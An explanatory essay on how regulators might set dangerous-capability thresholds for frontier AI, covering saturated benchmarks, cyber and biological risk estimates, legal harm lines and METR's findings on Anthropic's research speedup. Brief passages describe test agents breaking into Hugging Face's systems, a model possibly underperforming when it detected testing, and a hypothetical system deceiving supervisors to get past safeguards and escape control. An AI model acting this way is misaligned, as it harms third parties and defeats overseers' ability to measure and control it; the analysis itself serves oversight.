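A test stops being useful as a boundary once every new model passes it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has a widely used measure called the time horizon. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take skilled people. It then fits a curve to show how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and reports the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a one-hour time horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

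METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, which is at the top of the range METR's tasks cover. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its success rate falls to half, so when a model still does well on the longest tasks, that point lies beyond the data. The estimate therefore doesn't show whether Mythos Preview's time horizon was 20 hours or 200. METR's tasks would have been enough to show that the model had reached a legal limit of 16 hours, but not whether it had reached one of 100 hours. To test for the higher limit, a regulator would have had to find new tasks, pay experts to spend weeks on them, and finish before the next model came out.

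Cyber tests have also become too easy for current models. Anterola and colleagues rejected a popular set of hacking exercises as a measure because models now solve about 93% of them. OpenAI has retired two of the tests it used for its High level. Astra scored 100% on the browser test even at its lowest reasoning-effort setting, so OpenAI built a new version from 20 flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. While working on those, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

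Companies respond to saturation by writing their own tests, whose results are harder for outsiders to check or compare. For one cyber benchmark, Anterola and colleagues cite a best result of about 20% on the full public set and a GPT-5.5 score of 81.8% on a subset, using OpenAI's own software. A regulator who accepted either number without asking how the company obtained it could easily set the threshold in the wrong place.

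Harder tests can also be dangerous. In the summer of 2026, agents running an OpenAI cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to secure its equipment, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The commenter who worried that developers might find the dangerous threshold only by crossing it was thinking of training, but the incident shows that testing can cause harm too. OpenAI now keeps that test offline, which is safer but may show less of what a model could do with internet access.

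### The first model at OpenAI's highest level

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Because of that doubt, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, encrypted the model's weights, and began to monitor everything Astra did as an agent, including during training (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

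By 1 September the company had decided that Astra did meet the definition. Its experts had told Astra to attack a browser and the core of an operating system, both with strong defences, without giving it any ideas or guidance. Astra took 29 hours to break into the browser. The experts then found that this version lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra gained control of the operating system within 12 hours.

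The decision still depended on how to read the definition, which requires unknown flaws and working attacks in "many hardened real-world critical systems". Irregular, an outside company that tested Astra, found that it solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 34 for OpenAI's previous model. Astra succeeded against browsers, phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Someone who wanted to keep Astra below the line could have argued that a browser and an operating system aren't "many", or that Irregular's result was better evidence of what Astra could do against "hardened" systems. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading and accepted a delay of several weeks. A company whose product would be illegal above the line would have a strong incentive to choose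 the less cautious reading.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after it first raised the possibility. It initially limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and it extended its monitoring of the model's reasoning and actions to cover customers' use. In tests with prompts designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the previous model. OpenAI also uses further filters as a backup to these refusals.

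So even Critical, the highest level of OpenAI's framework, sets conditions for release that a company can meet. This is reasonable for a hacking tool that defenders also want, but it leaves open what should happen with a system that no safeguard could make acceptable. Unless the rewritten framework adds a higher level, a successor with far greater cyber abilities than Astra would also be labeled Critical.

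### Treating a threshold as crossed

Companies often apply safeguards because they can't rule out that a model has a dangerous ability, as OpenAI did with Astra in August and several developers did in 2025 over biological weapons risks. This makes sense because tests are poor at showing that a model lacks an ability. The approach reverses the burden of proof, so an inconclusive test counts against the model.

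In October 2024, Anthropic changed its policy to stop relying on tests chosen in advance and require a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. In its current policy, Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold, so it wants developers to make a strong argument for safety instead. The company acknowledges that people may have very different ideas of a good argument. That is a serious problem for a law, which should give two companies with the same evidence the same answer.

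Anthropic's recent decisions about biological weapons risk still depended heavily on judgement. It treats Claude Mythos 5 as having reached its first threshold, for known weapons. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the model's release, the company found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level training could use the model for this purpose. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 had not reached the second threshold, for new weapons, but called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models. It also thought that without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

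Those two findings are consistent only because of how Anthropic words the second threshold. Since May 2026 it has asked whether a model can replace scarce experts. In 2025 it asked whether a model could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. A model that significantly helps well-resourced attackers would come much closer to meeting the 2025 threshold. Anthropic says it changed the wording to match the real threat more closely. Mowshowitz objects that the new version ignores any route to a new weapon that doesn't involve replacing an expert.

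For the later Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again concluded that the model fell short of the second threshold, "with some uncertainty". An outside review by MCNAIR found that this conclusion depended mostly on evaluations run by people, which are slower and harder to repeat than automated tests. Anthropic was uncertain about both thresholds but treated only the first as crossed. No developer can completely rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, so a criterion based on "we can't rule it out" must also specify how much doubt is enough to treat the threshold as crossed. No company has published such a standard.

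### What the frameworks commit companies to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., December 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%.

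No company scored as high as 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, and most companies said only that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development. Most also scored close to zero on plans to look for dangers nobody had listed yet. Measures against loss of control were especially thin and were often just descriptions of research the company hoped to do.

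These scores call for caution because Stelling and colleagues judged companies' written commitments rather than their conduct, and compared a very young field with industries that have had decades of practice. They also did the work before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. But a regulator turning the frameworks into law would have to work from the written commitments, which were too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them.

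### Did the thresholds change anything?

Defenders of capability thresholds can point to steps companies have taken because of them, none of which required agreement on exactly where the danger begins. Besides the filters that Anthropic credits to its policy, its first biological threshold led to checks on who may bypass them and to stronger protection against theft. GovAI notes that the company has committed to keep at least this level of protection whatever its competitors do. OpenAI says it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with every launch since February. In August it stopped some of its work on Astra because of a definition it had written 16 months earlier, before any of its models came close to meeting it.

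This is good evidence that an imprecise threshold can be useful. A company that has to test for an ability will notice it sooner, and its safety staff can cite a written rule when colleagues want to launch. It is harder to know how much of the caution came from the thresholds. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview without having a cyber threshold, and OpenAI's two-week pause in training followed an actual break-in. Public embarrassment and fear of lawsuits might have produced some of the same safeguards anyway.

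Like Anthropic's filters, OpenAI's caution over Astra was a manageable sacrifice, since the company lost only a few weeks. No company is yet known to have permanently given up a valuable model because a test was inconclusive.

### A threshold for loss of control

Most of the thresholds described so far are about people misusing a model. But Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, included a threshold for a model's ability to copy itself and adapt without human help, a common example of a precursor trait. In October 2024 the company reduced this threshold to a checkpoint that prompts more testing, because it had decided that the abilities it originally had in mind didn't require stronger safeguards.

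The Anthropic policy now in force has a threshold closer to existential danger. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate ability to pursue goals by themselves and deceive others. A system crosses the threshold when it could plausibly commit sabotage that irreversibly makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this risk to matter first inside AI companies, where a model might interfere with the training of its successors or with evidence about their safety.

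This describes a precursor system better than any benchmark score does, and an inspector could check part of it by looking at what Heron can access and how much the company depends on it. Only the last part, the ability to act alone and deceive, requires testing. Anthropic suggests that while the risk is merely plausible, a developer's safety argument may rest mainly on what the model is unable to do. To accept that argument, the inspector would have to believe that Heron failed its sabotage tests because it couldn't pass them.

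## Can the boundary be set by calculating expected harm?

Capability tests measure what a model can do, but regulators care about how much harm it is likely to cause. If two companies had identical models, and one published the weights while the other kept its model in-house, the models would get the same test scores but pose very different risks. A criterion could instead limit expected harm, which is the sum of each bad outcome's probability multiplied by its severity.

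Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), of the research centre GovAI, worked out how to connect such a limit to capability thresholds. A government or company first decides how much risk it will accept, such as a one in a million chance per year that a model leads to an attack killing 1,000 people. Analysts then map how a model's abilities could lead to that outcome and estimate how capable a model must be for the risk to exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and testers check each new model against it.

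Setting the boundary by expected harm would give capability thresholds a justification they now mostly lack. Companies write their thresholds for hacking and for biological weapons separately, so they may unknowingly accept far more risk from one than from the other. Estimates in deaths or dollars would let them compare the two. A company that commits to a limit on expected harm in advance will also find it harder to decide, after testing, that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

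Someone still has to choose the limit, and regulators disagree about it even in industries with much longer safety records than AI. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, their limits range from one in a million per year to one in 100 billion. Koessler and colleagues also thought that risk estimates for AI were too unreliable to be the sole basis for decisions. They recommended using the estimates, alongside expert judgement, to help set capability thresholds.

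### The formula

Anterola and colleagues used this method in July 2026 to look for common thresholds for hacking and biological weapons. For each pathway, meaning each way of causing harm, they calculate:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

The calculation adds up the expected harm from each pathway, subtracts the harm that would happen without AI, and adjusts the result for how widely the company releases the model.

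*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example about ransomware gangs, which lock up a victim's files and demand payment. Ten gangs each make 200 attacks a year, 6.4% of the attacks succeed, and each success does $0.8 million of damage, for a total of about $102 million a year. The researchers checked these numbers by working out what each gang would earn. It would collect $2.1 million in ransoms, or $210,000 per member before costs if it has ten members, which seemed plausible to them.

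The expected harm attributed to an AI system depends on the baseline it is compared with. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that some developers compare a new model with their own previous one or with a competitor's, rather than with a world without AI. Each release can then look harmless while the total risk keeps rising. If each model is allowed to be 5% riskier than the last, the risk doubles after 15 releases.

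### What the cyber estimate found

Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, but most cybercrime never appears in such figures.

They divide the $500 billion among ten kinds of crime. For example, they assume that criminals make 80 million attempts a year to steal passwords by phishing (sending deceptive messages), and that 10% succeed and cost $10,000 each, or $80 billion in total. They then assume that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would let criminals make 20% more attempts, or 16 million, and that 12% of these would succeed, adding $19.2 billion. The same calculation for all ten crimes gives $67.9 billion of added harm a year if anyone can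 use the model through a public API, the interface that lets customers' software call it.

To judge the result, they borrow a reference line of $1 billion from Californian law. The three columns use the low, central and high estimates of today's cybercrime:

| How the company releases the model | Added harm if cybercrime costs $100 billion | $500 billion | $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
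| Public API | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Public API with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
| Internal use only | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion |

Most of the inputs are guesses, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge. Outside evidence supports the $500 billion total. It also supports, more loosely, the 60% success rate for attacks on large companies, which comes from Mythos Preview's results in the simulated network. They chose the split between the ten crimes so that it would add up to $500 billion. They also guessed how many extra attacks AI would cause and how much each form of release would reduce access.

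The result for a public API would hold even if the estimate of added harm were far too high. Using the central estimate of cybercrime, the added harm would have to be overestimated by a factor of nearly 70 for the true figure to be below $1 billion. The calculation ignores how AI helps defenders, but even if defensive AI cancelled out all the added phishing, fraud and other simple crime, about $18 billion would remain. The estimate may also be too low, because it applies the higher success rate only to the extra attempts. If the existing 80 million phishing attempts also began to succeed 12% of the time, phishing alone would add $35.2 billion instead of $19.2 billion.

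The result for vetted customers is much more fragile. It assumes that vetting cuts exposure to low-skilled criminals to a thousandth of the public level, and to well-organised groups attacking large companies to just under a hundredth. If all the guesses about vetting were a little over three times too optimistic, the added harm would exceed $1 billion. A regulator deciding whether a company may sell to vetted customers would therefore rely on numbers that nobody has measured. Anterola and colleagues treat these numbers as targets for an audit. By their central estimate, a company would have to show that its safeguards cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level.

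### Why the dollars don't set the threshold

The estimate depends little on the ability that worries people most, completing the simulated attack. A model that never completes it still adds $49.9 billion in expected harm, because about three quarters of the full estimate comes from simple crimes such as phishing and fraud. The lower figure assumes that the weaker model helps phishers as much as Mythos Preview does, which is doubtful, but it is about 50 times the reference line of $1 billion. A limit set at that line would have ruled out public release long before any model could complete the attack.

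Anterola and colleagues propose setting the threshold at the first complete attacks. They say it would stand even if the dollar figures changed, because it rests on the jump in ability from never succeeding to sometimes succeeding. So expected harm didn't determine the capability threshold even in the field with the best data, although Koessler and colleagues had hoped it would help to do so.

The $1 billion threshold in Californian law also applies to damage from a single incident, while the $67.9 billion estimate is a yearly total. A hundred thousand thefts of $10,000 each add up to $1 billion, but few people would call them a catastrophe. An expected-harm calculation counts them the same as a single $1 billion disaster. This is reasonable for an insurer, but it ignores whether a society can recover from the losses.

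### Why biology yields no threshold

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues measure harm in casualties and divide an attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to avoiding detection. They multiply the chances of success at each stage, because an attacker must get through all six.

Because the chances of success at each stage are multiplied, a model's knowledge of biology may matter less than it seems. Suppose an attack had only two stages, one requiring information and the other laboratory skill. If a novice had a 50% chance at the first and a 1% chance at the second, the overall chance would be 0.5%. A model that supplied perfect information would raise it only to 1%. But if laboratory automation raised the chance at the second stage to 20%, the overall chance would rise to 10%, even without better information. Anterola and colleagues think the practical barriers still hold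 but are weakening.

To turn this into a threshold, they need a test that today's models haven't saturated, that the field accepts, and that covers an attack from end to end. They found none. Models have saturated the long-form questions about planning an attack. The virology troubleshooting test isn't saturated, and several companies use it, but it covers only one stage of an attack. Anthropic's trials, which measure how much a model improves people's plans, come closest to an end-to-end test, but outsiders can't repeat the trials.

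The evidence from those trials is also noisy. Claude Opus 4 improved people's scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of the factor of 2 that Anthropic had chosen in advance as a warning sign. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and had no reported confidence intervals, so the rise and the fall could both be chance. Opus 4.6 might also have detected that it was being tested and performed below its ability.

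The lack of data on past attacks is harder to fix. Researchers can compare an estimate of harm from cyberattacks with breach reports and ransom payments, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that experts have to estimate the number of attempts, the chance of success and the casualties. Better interviews with experts could make those estimates more careful, but wouldn't show whether they were right. Anterola and colleagues therefore describe what a biological threshold would need but don't set a number.

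### What happens to the formula with extinction

Human extinction has no past cases, and its severity dominates the calculation. Suppose a law banned any model whose expected harm exceeded 50 deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, a model with a one in 160 million chance of causing extinction would reach the limit. If the chance were one in 16 billion, the expected harm would be half a death, and the model would be legal. No inspector could tell these two probabilities apart. If the law also counted future generations, inspectors would have to distinguish even smaller probabilities.

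Expert opinion can't supply the missing probability. Grey and Segerie collected estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe and found no standard method behind them. The investor Marc Andreessen puts it at 0%, the AI scientist Yann LeCun below 0.01%, Yoshua Bengio at 20%, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%. The estimates cover different outcomes, often with no time limit, and concern AI as a whole, but a regulator has to judge one model. Even a 0.01% chance of extinction comes to 800,000 expected deaths. A limit on expected deaths would therefore ban nothing under Andreessen's estimate and almost everything under any of the others.

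Another problem with loss of control is that experts haven't agreed on how it would happen. If the inspector applied the formula to Heron, the subtraction would be easy, because without AI nobody can lose control to it, but she would have no obvious way to count attempts. Suppose she knew that Heron had a one in a billion chance of escaping control. If that covered the whole release, the risk would be tiny. If it applied separately to each task, and customers gave Heron a million tasks a day, the chance of at least one escape within a year would be about 31%.

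She would also need to know how the chances of success at each step of an escape depend on each other. Suppose Heron would have to get past five safeguards and has a 10% chance against each. If the chances are independent, it gets past all five one time in 100,000. If a single skill, such as deceiving its supervisors, decides all five, it succeeds one time in ten. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, finds that most current risk models assume independence and that this is rarely justified, because an AI system's abilities tend to improve together. Adding the missing dependencies to a risk model quickly becomes unmanageable, since five quantities have 10 possible pairwise links and ten quantities have 45.

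The same paper describes a deeper difficulty, which is that there is little to check the answer against. Flood modelers can compare their predictions with flood records, but the catastrophes that AI risk models are meant to anticipate haven't happened, and nobody has documented the near misses well. Waiting for such outcomes before checking a model would defeat its purpose. Some researchers have tried using AI models in place of scarce human experts, but then the estimate of the danger comes from the same kind of system that might be dangerous.

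Workshop participants also thought that many current estimates are in effect lower bounds, because analysts can include only some of the ways a model could cause harm. A lower bound above the limit can justify restricting a model, but one below the limit can't show that the model is safe enough, and capability tests have the same weakness.

A regulator could add a safety margin to allow for what the estimate leaves out. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the EU's code of practice requires a margin to cover abilities that testers failed to bring out, later improvements to the model, and safeguards that people get around. They found that companies often set thresholds without one. Analysts could base the margin for hacking on the tenfold range in the cost of cybercrime, but for extinction they would have to guess the size of their own error.

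### Proposals for intolerable risk

Some researchers want to turn words such as "intolerable" into probabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes a proposal by Jackson and colleagues (2026) to model cyber threats with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each factor's probability depends on the factors that influence it. The network includes defences as well as the model's abilities, and it calculates the probability that a threat crosses a threshold that matters to regulators. A high enough probability could trigger an audit or a pause in deployment.

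A Bayesian network handles connected steps better than simple multiplication does, but it needs many more probabilities. A yes-or-no factor with ten yes-or-no causes requires 1,024 of them, one for each combination of causes. A basic Bayesian network also can't represent feedback, such as attackers and defenders responding to each other.

Touzet and colleagues (2025), whom the same paper summarises, suggest requiring firm guarantees against events that society considers categorically unacceptable, and using probabilities for the rest. This avoids having to choose a tolerable chance of extinction. But a developer would then have to guarantee that its model couldn't cause extinction, and nobody knows how to do that for a highly capable model.

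### The legal line at fifty people

Two American states have already written numerical thresholds for severe harm into law. The New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act, which covers frontier AI developers, defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. California's SB 53 uses the same figures.

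Legislators chose these numbers and can change them. *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a commentary on the New York bill, quotes an earlier version that set the line at 100 deaths or serious injuries. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the amendment as bringing the act closer to California's law. Matching another state's law makes compliance easier, but it is unrelated to where AI becomes dangerous.

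A legal threshold of 50 people covers existentially dangerous systems, but it can't separate them from far less dangerous ones. A model that helped someone kill 60 people would exceed it, although the world would recover from that terrible crime. Grey and Segerie reserve "catastrophic" for harm to about a tenth of humanity, roughly 16 million times the legal threshold, and they still distinguish that from an existential catastrophe, from which there is no recovery.

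The legal definition also fits precursors poorly. A model that designs a dangerous successor might never be involved in a fatal incident itself, and its developer could argue that the successor's actions weren't foreseeable. People could also lose control of the future gradually, through many small decisions rather than a single incident.

The low figure makes sense for these laws because they mainly require developers to disclose how they manage severe risks. If a law covers a harmless model by mistake, the developer has to do some extra paperwork. If lawmakers reused the definition in a ban, the ban could cover any model that might materially help with one large cyberattack.

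### Guesses that other people can correct

The best argument for calculating expected harm is that it exposes guesses people are already making. A company that releases a model has accepted some level of risk, whether or not it has written down a number. Anterola and colleagues published their inputs, so a critic can replace the ones she doubts and see whether the conclusion changes. Such changes show that their conclusion about public release is robust, but their conclusion about vetted customers is not. A critic can't run this test when a company says only that its model doesn't provide "meaningful uplift".

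Nuclear engineers made progress this way. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* cites the American *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, which broke the failure of a reactor into smaller events, estimated the probability of each, and combined the estimates. AI researchers can do some of this too, by running trials to measure how much a model helps a novice at one step of an attack. They can then correct that part of the estimate without waiting for a disaster. They could also measure how often an AI agent gets past a particular monitor. But the nuclear engineers could list most of the ways a reactor might fail, and nobody can do this for a general-purpose AI system.

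Even a poor estimate can help a regulator choose between safeguards. Two risk models might give estimates of the damage from cyberattacks that differ tenfold, but both predict that vetting customers prevents more of it than filtering requests. The regulator could then require vetting without knowing which estimate is right. A legal boundary based on expected harm needs a more accurate estimate, because the total determines which side of the boundary a system falls on.

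Koessler and colleagues warn that setting the boundary this way also gives developers a reason to produce low estimates. If Heron's maker estimates the chances of five steps and halves each one, the final probability falls by a factor of 32, though no single estimate looks unreasonable. They suggest giving each step to a different assessor or having the regulator check the figures. Both would help with hacking, because assessors can consult records of real attacks. Assessors have less evidence about loss of control, so a biased estimate might be as easy to defend as an honest one.

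For AI that automates AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose measuring how fast AI is improving instead of calculating expected harm. Nothing like this automation has happened before, so they consider it infeasible to model the ways it could cause harm.

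## Can the speed of AI research mark the boundary?

A model that is good at AI research leaves less time to apply any other criterion. Suppose Heron's maker has been releasing a new generation every year, and the inspector needs a month to examine each one. If Heron helps build the next generation in a fifth of the time, about ten weeks, the inspection would take up about 40% of that time, and a four-month laboratory study would end after the successor's release. Compute limits would also go out of date sooner. A limit that has to fall to a third of its value each year to keep up with better algorithms would have to fall to (1/3)⁵, or 1/243, of its value each year if algorithms improved five times as fast.

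This is the main reason many people consider the automation of AI research and development (AI R&D) the most important precursor. Anterola and colleagues add that defences built against one generation of models may not work against the next, and that models developed this quickly might be harder to understand. Faster research could also produce better defences, but they would have to be ready before the models they are meant to contain.

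Speed is also attractive because the inspector can measure it without deciding which abilities could cause a catastrophe. She needs scores for two models, the dates when they appeared, and a normal rate of progress to compare them with.

### How fast is too fast

Three leading companies have a threshold of this kind in their safety frameworks:

| Company | Speed | Compared with | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
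| Anthropic (July 2026) | Twice as fast | The fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research | A year's progress, by its April explanation |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Five times as fast | Equivalent progress in 2024 | "Several months" |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | "Substantially" faster | Historical rates | Not stated |

Anthropic created its threshold in March 2025, when it separated a dramatic acceleration of progress from the ability to automate entry-level research. Until its February 2026 policy, the baseline was the rate of progress from 2018 to 2024. In April, Anthropic changed it to the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The table uses the summary of the July policy in Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic also requires that the doubling be plausibly due to automation rather than more computing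 power or staff.

In Anthropic's example of "twice as fast", computing power grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of ninefold. Doubling the rate would fit two such years of progress into one, for a gain of 81-fold.

A model meets OpenAI's threshold if it causes a "generational" improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024 (for example, four weeks). OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, so this number may change. Google DeepMind's threshold does not include a number.

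### One test for three companies

Anterola and colleagues propose replacing these thresholds with a common test. Under this test, a company crosses the line when a model causes AI to progress at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months.

They argue that this is compatible with what the companies have already accepted, because the thresholds imply the same amount of *extra* progress. A company that moves at twice the normal speed for 12 months makes 24 months of progress, which is 12 months extra. One that moves at five times the normal speed for three months makes 15 months of progress, which is also 12 months extra. Google DeepMind's wording is compatible too, because "substantially" is so vague.

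The argument assumes that OpenAI's "several months" means three and that the two companies' baseline rates are the same. If "several months" means six, OpenAI's threshold implies 24 months of extra progress, twice as much as Anthropic's.

Even with those assumptions, the two thresholds would apply to different companies. A company that moves at five times the normal speed for three months and at normal speed for the next nine makes two years of progress in one, which meets Anthropic's threshold. But a company could move at twice the normal speed for a decade without meeting the common test. Anterola and colleagues intend this, because they want a minimum that no company can call stricter than its own policy. The drawback is that the test misses a steady doubling of speed, which is roughly what outside investigators reported at Anthropic less than four months later.

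### Did Mythos Preview cross the line?

The test needs a single score for how capable a model is. Anterola and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Individual benchmarks become too easy, but the index keeps working as long as some of its components are still hard. It can be useful even if it misses some of a model's capabilities, because the test depends on how quickly the score rises, not on its level.

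They apply the test to Claude Mythos Preview, using Anthropic's own version of the index. Mythos Preview scored 161 in results Anthropic published on 7 April 2026. The previous leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, was 61 days old, short of the required three months, so they go back to Opus 4.5. That model came out 134 days before Mythos Preview and scored 145.

(161 − 145) ÷ 134 × 365 ≈ 43.6 points a year

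The baseline for the normal rate is the period from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when the score rose from 122 to 138 in 357 days.

(138 − 122) ÷ 357 × 365 ≈ 16.4 points a year

The ratio is 2.66, so Mythos Preview doesn't cross a line set at five. The score rose 16 points in each period, but Anthropic made the second gain in 134 days instead of 357. To reach a ratio of five, Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175.

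With Anthropic's multiple of two, the verdict flips. It also depends on which earlier models supply the normal rate and which one serves as the comparison. The first row below contains the two ratios that Anterola and colleagues calculate, and the others apply the same method to different stretches of Anthropic's scores:

| Normal rate taken from | Points a year | Ratio, compared with Opus 4.5 | Ratio, compared with Opus 4.6 |
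|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 to February 2025 | 16.4 | 2.66 | 3.29 |
| March 2024 to November 2025 | 13.3 | 3.27 | 4.04 |
| February to November 2025 | 9.4 | 4.66 | 5.75 |

Anthropic's scores rose slowly for most of 2025. A regulator who took those nine months as normal would find Mythos Preview just below the threshold, or above it if she also dropped the three-month minimum. Anterola and colleagues avoid the bottom row by fixing the baseline in or before 2024. They have a good reason to fix it at some date, because a baseline that moved with recent progress would keep rising during a long acceleration, and the criterion might never be met.

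Small errors in the scores also affect the ratio. Anterola and colleagues took the scores from a PDF and warn that they are imprecise. If Mythos Preview's true score were up to two points higher or lower, the ratio could be anywhere from 2.3 to 3.0.

A company could also change the result by waiting to publish a score. If Anthropic had published the same score 45 days later, the ratio would have fallen just below two. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use the date when a model became available inside the company. They suggest that auditors might have to check this date, because companies don't always publish it.

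### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR, the nonprofit behind the time-horizon measure, has examined Anthropic's evidence on this subject repeatedly in 2026. In May, it reviewed the company's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models carried a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence inadequate. The argument relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. The argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before automating all of it. METR would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone, but its own tests supported the conclusion, as did the absence of any public report of such automation since Opus 4.6's release.

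Few outsiders could have done this review because, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's argument relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including its internal research tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration.

In its public risk report that August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. METR read a private version of the report, in which the company was less certain. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate there was a speedup of just under two times. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk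 Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

On the same day, METR published a much deeper investigation. It had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time investigators inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They studied internal benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The investigators had scores for unreleased models but didn't ask to try those models.

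Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This applies to well-specified tasks, whose results someone can grade. The published estimates vary widely:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
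| The same index under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval in the first row is narrower than the real uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score. The second row shows the results under different assumptions, for instance about how task difficulty varies. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure in the third row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

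METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers go faster. That is a legitimate concern, and arguably a safety concern, but the redactions leave the public to rely on benchmark scores and METR's own account. Full publication might not have resolved the question either, because METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible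 interpretations.

### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic said in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation and hasn't seen the unredacted report, thinks the company has already met it. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

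One reason for the disagreement is the wording of Anthropic's threshold, which applies when the company observes or expects a doubled rate of progress. A company that tells investors it may imminently meet the threshold comes close to saying that it expects to, but it can still argue that "may" does not mean "expects".

The result also depends on the baseline. Anthropic is exactly at the line if progress is twice as fast as the average between March 2024 and October 2025, and if that average is the right comparison. But its policy now refers to the *fastest* sustained rate before AI contributed much, and its scores rose faster in the first year after March 2024 than in the rest of the period. Measured against that year, using the rates in the Mythos Preview calculation, METR's doubling becomes an increase to about 1.6 times the baseline rate.

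The April wording gives a different answer because it compared progress with what would have happened without AI. If the rate has risen from 1 to 2 and AI is responsible for 80% of the rise, the rate without AI would have been 1.2. Progress is then 1.67 times as fast as it would have been, and Anthropic is below the threshold.

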